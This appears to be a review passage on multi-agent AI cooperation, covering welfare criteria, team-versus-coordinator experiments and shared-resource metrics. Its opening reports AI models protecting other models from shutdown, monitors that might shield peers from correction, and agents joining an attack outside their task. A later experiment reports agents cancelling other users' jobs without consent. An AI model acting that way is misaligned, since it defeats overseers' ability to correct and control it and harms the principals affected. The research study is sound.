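Caring about each other's welfare could make agents' cooperation more useful, because they would sometimes help when self-interest would not lead them to. For example, an agent might give up its place in a queue so that another agent can finish work that would otherwise stall. But the first agent's principal then waits longer and may not have agreed to that. The help raises total utility only if the second agent's principal gains more than the first agent's principal loses.

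The danger is greater when one model has to check another. Some safety methods rely on a monitor to report misbehaviour, and a monitor that cares about the agent it watches might shield it from correction or shutdown. Cassel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which all eight models tested took steps to protect another model from being shut down. They also discuss an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part, although the attack was outside their task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some joined from "a general inclination to help their peers", even when doing so lowered their own scores.

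This evidence does not establish that welfare regard leads to collusion. Cassel and colleagues say that the agents in the Hugging Face attack may have seen the group as a larger self. Agents can also imitate one another's cheating without caring about one another. In Cassel and colleagues' experiments, the helpful behaviour might come from general helpfulness or an aversion to signs of distress. They saw no model secretly sabotage research to protect another, and models almost never refused the experiments most valuable for safety. Most of the tests involved only two agents, so they provide little evidence about larger groups.

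### Where should the system end?

Counting more people can also favour cooperation. Suppose each unit sold in the market with two sellers causes 6 units of pollution damage to the neighbours. After subtracting this damage, competition produces a total of 64 − 48 = 16, and the cartel produces 54 − 36 = 18. The cartel is better than competition if only the sellers count, worse if the buyers also count, and better again if the neighbours count too.

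Researchers draw the boundary of a system in different places. *Fair Agents* (2026), which concerns personalised recommendations in areas such as tourism, includes users, providers and third parties, and gives each group at least one agent to represent it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a way of choosing between outcomes on behalf of its stakeholders, but leaves out the company that controls it. This prevents the company's profits from influencing which outcome counts as best, but it also hides any loss to the company. Boundaries can also shift, because a system's agents and the links between them may change once it is in use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore calls defining the boundary for an evaluation "itself non-trivial".

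Whether the AI agents themselves belong inside the boundary is another open question. Cassel and colleagues are uncertain whether models have welfare. If models do, weighting copied agents only by the principals they represent would ignore the agents' own welfare.

One objection to counting everyone affected is that it makes the measure unusable. Effects spread through prices, traffic and pollution to more people than anyone can list, and each person adds another utility to estimate and compare. An analyst who had to include them all could never finish evaluating a cartel.

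Comparing two outcomes takes less information than the objection implies. If the measure is a sum, anyone who fares equally well in both outcomes cancels out, so an analyst needs to count only those the choice affects. (Rank-weighted formulas lack this advantage because they fail separability.) Rough estimates may also be enough. In the pollution example, the cartel is better only if each unit causes more than 5 of damage, so an analyst who is confident that the damage is below 2 doesn't need the exact figure. In the two-car example, splitting up is better unless the car on the beachfront harms the residents by more than 2.

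An analyst can also leave some effects out of the sum and set a limit on them instead. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) discusses both approaches to harm to outsiders: including it through cost–benefit analysis or welfare functions, and capping it with tradable permits. A cap avoids valuing each unit of harm, though someone still has to choose the limit. The paper cautions that no single economic method may capture all the effects.

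The objection is strongest when the unknown effects are large enough to reverse the result. If the pollution damage could be anywhere between 1 and 10 per unit, an analyst cannot tell from the total whether the cartel or competition is better. The analyst can still report the sellers' profit, the buyers' gain and the range of possible damage separately, so that readers can see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

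## What do experiments with AI agents show about cooperating, competing and working alone?

Experiments with AI agents measure how much agents actually gain by acting together, while payoff tables show how much they could gain. The experiments usually give the same work to a team and to a single agent and compare the results. But the team may also have more computing time, less information per agent or different instructions, and any of these can cause a difference in results that has little to do with cooperation.

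### One agent each, or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied users who have to share something scarce. In a silent team, each user has an agent and the agents can't message one another. In a communicating team, they can. A coordinator is a single agent that serves all the users at once. The researchers tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 77 scenarios, normally running each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The scenarios came from four settings:

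- Between 4 and 16 researchers run jobs overnight on one budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.
- Four programmers want to merge changes into shared software before a release deadline, but the test machines can't check all the changes in time.
- Urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic, which has to move a routine appointment to fit each of them in.
- Between 4 and 16 people place one food order or make one booking together.

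In one of the token-budget scenarios, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs her results for an executive review on Monday, while Rosa says Friday is fine for hers. An even split would give each researcher 25 million tokens, less than a third of what Rosa's job needs, so a good plan has to put some jobs ahead of others. Paliskara and colleagues scored each night by the total value of the work finished, as a share of the highest possible total. This score is a world utility set by the experimenters. The agents never saw the values assigned to the work and had to infer the priorities from what the users told them.

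Communicating teams did worse than coordinators in all four settings. The table gives average scores for three of them, as percentages of the best possible outcome:

| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merging changes | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 71 | 83 | 85 | 89 |
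| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 70 | 85 | 45 | 60 |

With the token budget, the best outcome was worth 3.3 times what the Opus 5 teams achieved. This ratio resembles a price of anarchy, although there is no evidence that the teams had reached an equilibrium. Having separate agents explains only part of the loss, because the coordinator, which had no other agents to disagree with, still fell 36 points short of the optimum, compared with 70 points for the teams.

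Messages helped with the token budget, where teams without them reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen with one version of GPT-5.6, and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5. All jobs start automatically, so when an agent does nothing, its user's jobs keep using the budget. The larger teams' lower scores were most closely associated with tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

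GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A measure that counts only the value of finished work can therefore give higher scores to agents that cancel other people's jobs without consent.

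### What closes the gap

Paliskara and colleagues also tried adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directs the use of the token budget. This raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on the lead's powers, its instructions and the size of the team. In scenarios with four or eight users, leads explicitly told to rank jobs by value for the resources they used even beat the coordinator. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because every lead was told to put the budget "where it does the most good per token", while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone."

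When programmers were merging changes, knowing the priorities mattered more than having a lead. In the hardest scenario, four changes need 130 minutes of testing and only 105 minutes remain. The best plan drops a text-formatting change and keeps a security fix that customers are waiting for. The results on this scenario, as shares of the best plan's value, were:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
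|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team with a lead, the order of priority and a decision to drop the last change | 95% | 96% |
| Opus 5 team with the order of priority but no lead | 97% | – |
| Sonnet 5 team with the order and an instruction to drop the last change, but no lead | – | 95% |

The rows with an order of priority come from only five runs each, but the differences are large. The coordinator and the team's agents all had instructions to merge the most valuable set of changes. The coordinator could compare four programmers' explanations of why their changes mattered, while each team agent started with only one explanation. Once the team's agents had the same order of priority, they no longer needed a single decision-maker.

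The clinic results suggest a different cause. Each caller had an agent, so a team contained between 17 and 52 agents. An agent succeeded if it booked its urgent patient in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment. For one version of GPT-5.6, spreading the facts about a patient over several calls lowered the team's success rate from 92.8% to 56.9%, while the coordinator's fell only from 96.8% to 92.6%. For Opus 5, spreading the facts made almost no difference. When an Opus 5 team failed a patient in the spread-out condition, the agent handling the case already had every relevant fact 57% of the time. More often than not, it had booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

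Three extra instructions fixed most of this: don't send an urgent patient elsewhere, act on information that comes from another caller, and make the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. The coordinators scored 84.3% and 74.2%. Much of the gap therefore came from agents misjudging what the clinic wanted rather than from an unavoidable disadvantage of having many agents. These results don't show that teams are better than coordinators when both have clear instructions, because the coordinators' scores are consistent with what they achieved without the extra instructions.

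Sending messages did not help the clinic teams much, and it made the Opus 5 teams less successful. Silent Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for communicating teams on the same runs. Silent agents could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, which gave them much of what they needed.

In group orders and bookings, the problem was that messages often arrived too late. In each scenario, one user makes a particular request, such as eating early because of medication, and the outcome is whether the final order or booking respects it. Coordinators managed this about twice as often as teams. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message reached it before it acted in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this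 rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with 47% when only a lead could check out and 46% when the cases were rerun unchanged.

### Two agents on one piece of software

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents fully compatible goals, whereas the users in those experiments wanted different things. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents each add one feature to the same software. They work on separate copies but can send each other messages. The features can coexist, but they affect overlapping parts of the code. A program then merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds if the result passes the tests for both features.

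Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, succeeded on 25% of tasks. A single agent that had to write both features succeeded about twice as often. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work, but the drop was larger than that alone would explain. If every agent had the same independent chance of success as in the pairs, the rates would have been about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

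The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but the messages made no significant difference to their success. Messaging did reduce conflicts between edits, especially when an agent sent a plan at the start. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of cases with such a plan and 51.5% of cases without one. But avoiding the same lines of code is easier than agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but still failed because they never discussed which values their code should use.

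Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find out why coordination broke down. In 42% of them, one agent had explained its work clearly and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. Only 26% came from a failure to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved only three out of ten. The difficulty therefore does not come from dividing the work. Like the clinic results, this suggests that the disadvantage of using separate agents depends on how the agents behave, and could shrink as they improve.

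Newer models merge more of their work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most of them unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged a high share of its changes and did substantial work on shared files.

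All the games were bad, however. They didn't run at a playable speed, and their interfaces were baffling. A high merge rate shows that agents can combine their changes, but it is weak evidence that the combined product is good. Making one agent the chief executive, to assign work to the others, made little difference. That fits the software-release experiment, where a lead without guidance made the team worse.

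### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Whether a team helps depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In independent teams, the agents work separately and a program puts their answers together. Centralised teams have a lead agent, decentralised ones discuss the task among themselves, and hybrid ones do both. The table shows the average success rates of single agents and of the best kind of team, with the change that each kind of team brought relative to a single agent:

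| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
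| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

On average, using a team instead of a single agent made almost no difference (−0.3%). Teams did better on the financial tasks because those divide naturally. One agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. The Minecraft tasks depend on a sequence of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts it. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, which takes only a moment to look up, another handled the inventory, which every agent can already see, and only the third did necessary work.

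Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is little room to improve and coordination still takes effort. The results in the table fit this only loosely. A single agent completed 62.9% of the office tasks, yet a decentralised team did slightly better. On the command-line tasks, single agents were well below the threshold, yet the best team barely improved on them. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether teams fail to help because single agents already score well or because the tasks don't divide. The full statistical model, which also uses features such as the number of tools, correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the cases held back for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

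Checking one another's work may also matter, though less than the largest estimate below suggests. From the extra work visible in the agents' records, the researchers estimate that coordination failures multiplied errors 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. But the teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, and the multiplier did not help to predict performance once the model included other features.

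### Computation and scattered information

Teams often use much more computation than single agents, so a team's success may show only that more computation helps. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same total number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. The team structures included debate and a chain of agents that each handle one step. At every budget except the smallest, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

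With 500 reasoning tokens, for example, single agents averaged 39.0% and debating teams, the best team structure, averaged 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, debating teams led 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models could do hardly any useful reasoning with so few.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team's agents write on the basis of C. Then

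I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising information can lose some of what it says about the answer, but can't add to it. A single agent could in principle write the same messages itself and answer from them exactly as the team would, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher than the team's.

The argument depends on the agent making perfect use of everything it sees. Real models can overlook facts in long or cluttered documents, so a team that filters the material may do better. The argument also leaves out time. Several agents can search different places at once, which may be worth the extra cost if the answer is urgent.

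Teams have more trouble when information is scattered among their members. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to every agent favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were spread among them. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. This is a reason to use a coordinator where one agent can see all the information, but some principals may not want to share theirs with it.

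Searching for security flaws suits a large team better, since an agent that misses one flaw doesn't spoil another agent's work. Anthropic had 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 102,000 tokens per flaw. Agents working separately, each on its own section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

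However, the group may not have been three times as efficient. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the separate agents had been told to look. Within the core code, Anthropic judges that the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. The group may therefore have done better because it chose where to look, which agents could also do without cooperating. Letting separate agents search all the code would test this. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so it is better to use both if the budget allows.

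Only some of these comparisons hold computation equal:

| Comparison | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela: questions that combine facts | Same total of reasoning tokens | Single agent wins or ties |
| Kim and colleagues: six benchmarks | Same limit on total reasoning steps | Depends on the task |
| Khatua and colleagues: two software features | Up to 100 actions for each agent, so more for a pair | Single agent wins |
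| Paliskara and colleagues: users sharing a resource | Teams used more tokens | Coordinator wins unless the team gets extra help |
| Anthropic: security flaws | 27 million tokens against 6.5 million | Group finds more, at similar cost within the core code |

Unequal computation matters most when the side with more of it wins, because the extra computation could explain the win. It can't easily explain why the pairs of programmers lost, since they could take more actions in total. The same goes for the users who shared a resource. Communicating Opus 5 teams used about 3.4 billion tokens to run 74 of those scenarios once, out of 5.4 billion for all the arrangements together. Even an equal limit doesn't guarantee equal use. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance.

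### Telling agents to maximise the total

If separate agents do badly because each looks after its own interests, an obvious remedy is to tell them all to maximise the total. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tried this with five small language models. Each model starts with a supply of energy and uses some whenever it generates text, at a cost of

0.015 × (number of tokens) × √(size of the model in billions of parameters).

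It earns energy by answering exam questions, and agents that correctly answer the same question split the reward. It can also donate energy to others. An agent that runs out stops working until another agent gives it some. In one version, the prompt told each agent to maximise its own energy, and in the other, the total energy of the group. The averages over five runs of 30 rounds were:

| Model | Energy earned per unit spent: own goal | Group goal | Rounds active: own goal | Group goal |
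|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 1.39 | 0.71 | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1.13 | 0.91 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.42 | 0.86 | 30.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.38 | 0.36 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

Agents with their own goals never donated. With the group goal, the smaller models gave energy to the two largest whenever those ran out. Gemma spent 29% of its turns on donations and ran out in two of the five runs. Survival was therefore more even with the group goal, but hardly higher overall. The five agents were active for a total of 112 rounds out of a possible 150, compared with 109 when they had their own goals.

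The cooperative goal also lowered the total energy it was meant to increase. Donations only move energy between agents, so they don't reduce the total by themselves. But the largest models earned back less than half of what they spent, so donated energy soon disappeared. To increase the total, the small models should have kept their energy and let the large ones stop. When Hansen and colleagues charged every model the same price per token, all five earned more than they spent, and none ran out of energy or donated any. The cooperative goal did harm only when agents could act on it by giving energy to others that spent more than they earned.

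Discussion also used energy, because every agent recommended actions to all the others at the start of each round. It was therefore worthwhile only if it saved more energy than it used by preventing clashes, in which agents picked the same question. There were 21 clashes per run without discussion, compared with 13 with discussion when agents had their own goals and 9 when they had the group goal. Yet most agents survived longer without discussion because they saved energy by not talking. With the group goal, the 8-billion-parameter model stayed active for all 30 rounds without discussion, compared with 19 with it.

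The models were small, and five runs are too few for the smaller differences to mean much. The donations are still a useful example of agents adopting the right goal but misjudging how to achieve it.

### When the resource is scarce

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies a case where the agents can't talk and have no coordinator. Seven devices share a resource, such as charging points for electric cars, that has room for only C of them. In each round, every device either tries to use the resource or holds back. If at most C devices try, those that tried gain a point and the others lose one. If more than C try, the resource is overloaded, so those that tried lose a point and the others gain one.

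In the simplest population, each device tries to use the resource with probability C/7, where C is the number of devices the resource has room for. In more sophisticated populations, small language models forecast demand from recent rounds, and the devices learn whether to follow the forecast or do the opposite. The most sophisticated devices also form groups with others that behave similarly. When the resource had room for four or more devices, the most sophisticated populations overloaded it least often, and with room for five or more they almost never did. With room for three or fewer, the simplest population overloaded it least often.

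This happens because learning makes devices act alike. When seven devices choose independently, their fluctuations partly cancel out, but when they act as a single herd, demand swings between none and all seven. Johnson's measure of these swings adds the squares of the group sizes. Seven independent devices would score 7, two groups of three and one device alone score 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, and a herd of seven scores 7² = 49. With room for only one device, the grouped population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, whereas the rate would be about 26% if each device tried independently with probability 1/7.

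This is weaker evidence against intelligence than the paper's title suggests. The coin-tossers, the simplest population, benefit from a designer who sets their probability using the capacity and the number of devices. The language models are told neither number. The score also ignores unused capacity. With room for one device, the coin-tossers would leave the resource empty in about 34% of rounds, and devices that never tried to use it would get a perfect score.

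Johnson also reports that when the resource had room for only one device, some devices won 84.2% of rounds even though the system failed. Using the resource counts as a win only if it isn't overloaded, which was the case in 8.5% of rounds. Nearly all of these wins must therefore have come from holding back while others caused the overload, so the winners avoided a loss but rarely got to charge.

The models had between 124 million and 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Johnson argues that this size is realistic for cheap devices without a reliable connection. He also cites a test in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game and the more capable models did worse. Anthropic saw a similar problem when its agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs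 that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Acting at random is only a partial solution. If seven cars share two charging points and each tries to charge with probability 2/7, three or more will still turn up in about 32% of rounds. A booking system that admitted two cars at a time would prevent this, as long as the cars could communicate with it and followed its decisions.

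## What should be measured to judge a system healthy?

A perfect score in Johnson's experiment with shared charging points could mean that no device ever charged. Every single measure has gaps like this, including total utility. Seven criteria fill some of the gaps that a total leaves:

- **Efficiency:** how close the total comes to the highest possible one. The two cars' total of 6 looks poor only next to the 8 they could have had.
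- **Equality:** how evenly the agents share the total. The cars get 8 between them whether they take turns on route A or one of them always has it.
- **Sustainability:** whether the gains can last. A fishing fleet can raise this year's catch by emptying the sea.
- **Peace:** how much the agents attack or obstruct one another.
- **Participation:** who does the work that benefits everyone.
- **No member worse off than alone:** whether each agent gains by taking part.
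- **No subgroup better off leaving:** whether some of the agents would do better by themselves. Economists call the set of outcomes that pass this test the core.

These criteria concern only the members, so they can't detect harm to outsiders.

### Four indicators from an apple orchard

The first four criteria have standard formulas. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced them for a simple video game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. In the game, agents collect apples, which grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. If agents take every apple in a patch, none grow back there until the game restarts. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, without directly affecting either agent's score.

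For N agents playing for T steps, let Rᵢ be agent i's total reward and tᵢ the average step at which it collects a reward. The indicators, averaged over many games, are:

- Efficiency = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T
- Equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents) / [2N(R₁ + … + R_N)]
- Sustainability = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N
- Peace = (NT − total steps that agents spend removed from the game) / T

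Equality is one minus the Gini index, so it is 0.75 if car 1 always has route A and 1 if the cars take turns. Peace is the average number of agents in play.

The agents learned by trial and error, each for its own reward. At first they moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 games they had become so good at harvesting that they began to strip the orchard, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. From about game 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered, and they eventually rose slightly above their original levels. Peace fell throughout this recovery because the agents had learned to knock one another out of the game. With fewer agents harvesting, the apples had time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents used the orchard much less sustainably.

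Measuring only efficiency and sustainability would therefore have missed the fighting that kept the orchard alive. The peace metric can also miss conflict, because it counts only attacks that hit. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam, and that agent took over a territory and collected more apples than the others. If the others had learned to stay away, the peace score would have been nearly perfect.

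The sustainability formula depends on when agents collect rewards and does not measure what they leave behind. If agents wait until step 990 of 1,000 and then strip the orchard, they score about 995, while agents that harvest steadily score about 500.

How much information an indicator adds also depends on the game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses the same four indicators, but in its game the attacker loses 1 point per attack and the target loses 50. Fighting therefore lowers efficiency directly, so peace adds less than it did in the original game.

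### Who does the work

In Clean Up, the supply of apples depends on agents cleaning a river, which earns them no reward. Equality of rewards doesn't show who cleaned, so *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) adds two measures: the total time that agents spend cleaning, and how evenly they share it. The second applies the equality formula to cleaning time, with N − 1 in place of N, so that it is 0 when one agent does all the cleaning.

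Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Pairs rewarded with their average number of apples always split into one cleaner and one free rider, so their evenness score was 0. Pairs trained to care about both the other's reward and fairness scored 0.74. The two kinds of pair cleaned about equally often (0.28 and 0.30 cleaning actions per step), but the pairs that shared the work collected 0.31 apples per step, while the others collected 0.18. The training differed in other ways, so sharing the work may not explain the whole difference in apples collected.

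Uneven work is common even in groups that collect many apples. Mohamed and colleagues compared nine training methods for groups of five. Under eight of them, the two poorest agents did between 71% and 100% of the cleaning, where an equal share would be 40%. In groups of seven, the two poorest did 86% of the cleaning under one method and received 5% of the apples. Under another method, which made agents dislike inequality, they did 34% of the cleaning and received 24% of the apples.

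Recent language models also leave the work to fewer agents over time. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested eight models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in a harder Clean Up where agents must discover which tools remove which waste. Each team had five copies of one model and played five rounds on the same map. The researchers counted the effective number of cleaners,

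1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²),

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. Five equal shares give 5, and one agent doing 60% while the others do 10% each gives 2.5. The number fell from round to round for nearly every model.

A fall in the number of agents cleaning can mean either specialisation or free-riding, and measuring total cleaning helps to tell them apart. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both cleaning and rewards high with fewer cleaners. Teams of four other models, including GPT-6-Sol, cleaned less in later rounds and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". This problem was not visible in measures of equality, because GPT-6-Sol's agents shared their apples as evenly as Claude's but had far fewer.

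### Would the members stay?

A group can score well on all these measures while some members would do better elsewhere, and so would have reason to leave if they could. Guo and colleagues also ran teams with one agent from each of five models. These teams collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, and its reward fell far below what it had received in a team of its own copies.

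The minimum test is whether each member gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. Either car can guarantee itself 3 by taking route A, so taking turns passes the test, but always sending the same car down route B fails because that car gets only 2.

The core applies the same test to every subgroup. Let v(S) be the most a subgroup S could get by itself, and suppose the agents can divide the proceeds as they like. A division is in the core if it shares out everything the whole group can get and gives every subgroup S at least v(S) in total.

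For example, three delivery companies save a total of 12 by sharing a depot. Companies 1 and 2 could save 9 without company 3, and no other subgroup could save anything. If the three divide the savings equally, each gets 4. The total is as high as possible, the shares are equal and every company does better than it would alone, but companies 1 and 2 get only 8 together and could get 9 by leaving. A division of 5, 5 and 2 would keep them in, so a stable division in this case has to be unequal.

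Sometimes no division is stable. If any two of the three companies could save 9 together, each pair would need at least 9 to stay, so the three pairs' totals would have to add up to at least 27. But each company belongs to two pairs, so those totals always add up to twice the total saving of 12, or 24. The core is therefore empty, and whatever division the companies agree on, some pair could save more by leaving.

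The test is harder to apply when those who leave still affect the rest. Fishermen who abandon an agreement still fish in the same lake, so their catch depends on how the others respond. An analyst has to assume a response before calculating v(S).

Many AI experiments do not test whether agents would choose to keep cooperating. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) reports the four orchard indicators for agents programmed by a language model. It acknowledges that their cooperation comes from optimising the whole group and is not an equilibrium for self-interested agents. High scores in such a study therefore show only what the group can achieve.

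### A shared lake for language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that many later studies of language-model agents use. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and talk with each other. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, and the agents can continue indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

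GovSim measures how long the resource survives, the share of runs in which it lasts all 12 months, and each agent's total catch. Efficiency is the group's catch as a share of the sustainable maximum, 12 × 50 = 600 tons. Equality is again one minus the Gini index, and over-usage is the share of catches above the sustainable level. These are some of the results, averaged over the fishing scenario and two others about grazing and pollution:

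| Model | Runs survived | Months survived | Efficiency | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 55.0% | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 48.8% | 91.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 30.3% | 89.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 16.7% | 90.7% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 16.7% | 57.3% | 20.0% |

These models are long out of date, but the table is still useful for judging the measures. Llama-3-70B destroyed the resource in the first month of every run and still scored 90.7% on equality, because its agents shared the last fish fairly. Over-usage is also misleading, because it was lower for Llama-3-8B, which never got past the first month, than for Qwen-110B, which sometimes survived the year. The measure counts how many catches are too large, but not by how much, so one agent that empties the lake raises it less than several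 agents that each take slightly too much.

### The System Health index

*The Subtle Art of Defection* uses GovSim to test what happens when one agent in a group stops cooperating. The researchers scripted six kinds of behaviour: greed, deception, threats, punishment, grabbing resources first, and panic buying. With an uncooperative agent, groups typically collapsed within one to seven rounds. The agent destroyed the resource fastest when it was greedy or grabbed resources first. Deception took longer, and punishment did the least damage because it started only after another agent broke the rules.

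The abstract contrasts this with "perfect system stability" among cooperative agents, but only the two GPT models achieved that. Cooperative groups of Llama-3.3-70B agents survived in 20% of runs, and cooperative groups of Mistral-7B agents survived in none.

The paper prints the formula for its System Health score as

H = 100 × [m̂ + q̂ + q̂ + (1 − ê) + (1 − ô)] / 5,

where m is survival time, q the survival rate, e inequality and o over-usage. The hat means that each value is divided by its maximum. The formula includes the survival rate twice and leaves out the agents' gain, although the paper lists gain among its measures.

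The published scores don't follow from this formula. With an uncooperative agent, GPT-4.1-mini groups lasted 5.2 of 12 rounds and never survived to the end. Their average gain was 47.7, their inequality 0.3 and their over-usage 34.4%. If the maximum is 12 rounds for survival time, 1 for inequality and 100% for over-usage, the formula gives

100 × (0.433 + 0 + 0 + 0.7 + 0.656) / 5 = 35.8,

but the published score is 16.6. To get 16.6, the second q̂ has to be replaced by gain, and each value has to be divided by the larger of that model's own two results, with and without an uncooperative agent. Inequality and over-usage then contribute nothing, because both were highest in this row:

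100 × (5.2/12 + 0 + 47.7/120 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 16.6.

The same calculation reproduces all 12 published scores. The double q̂ is therefore probably a misprint, but the choice of maximum matters more, because it gives every model a different scale. The last column below recalculates the scores on one scale, with maximums of 12 rounds, 100% survival, a gain of 120, inequality of 1 and over-usage of 100%:

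| Group | Runs survived | Rounds survived | Published score | Score on one scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, all cooperative | 100% | 12.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, one uncooperative | 20% | 6.0 | 23.2 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, all cooperative | 20% | 8.0 | 79.7 | 55.9 |
| Mistral-7B, all cooperative | 0% | 1.0 | 64.0 | 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B, one uncooperative | 0% | 1.0 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

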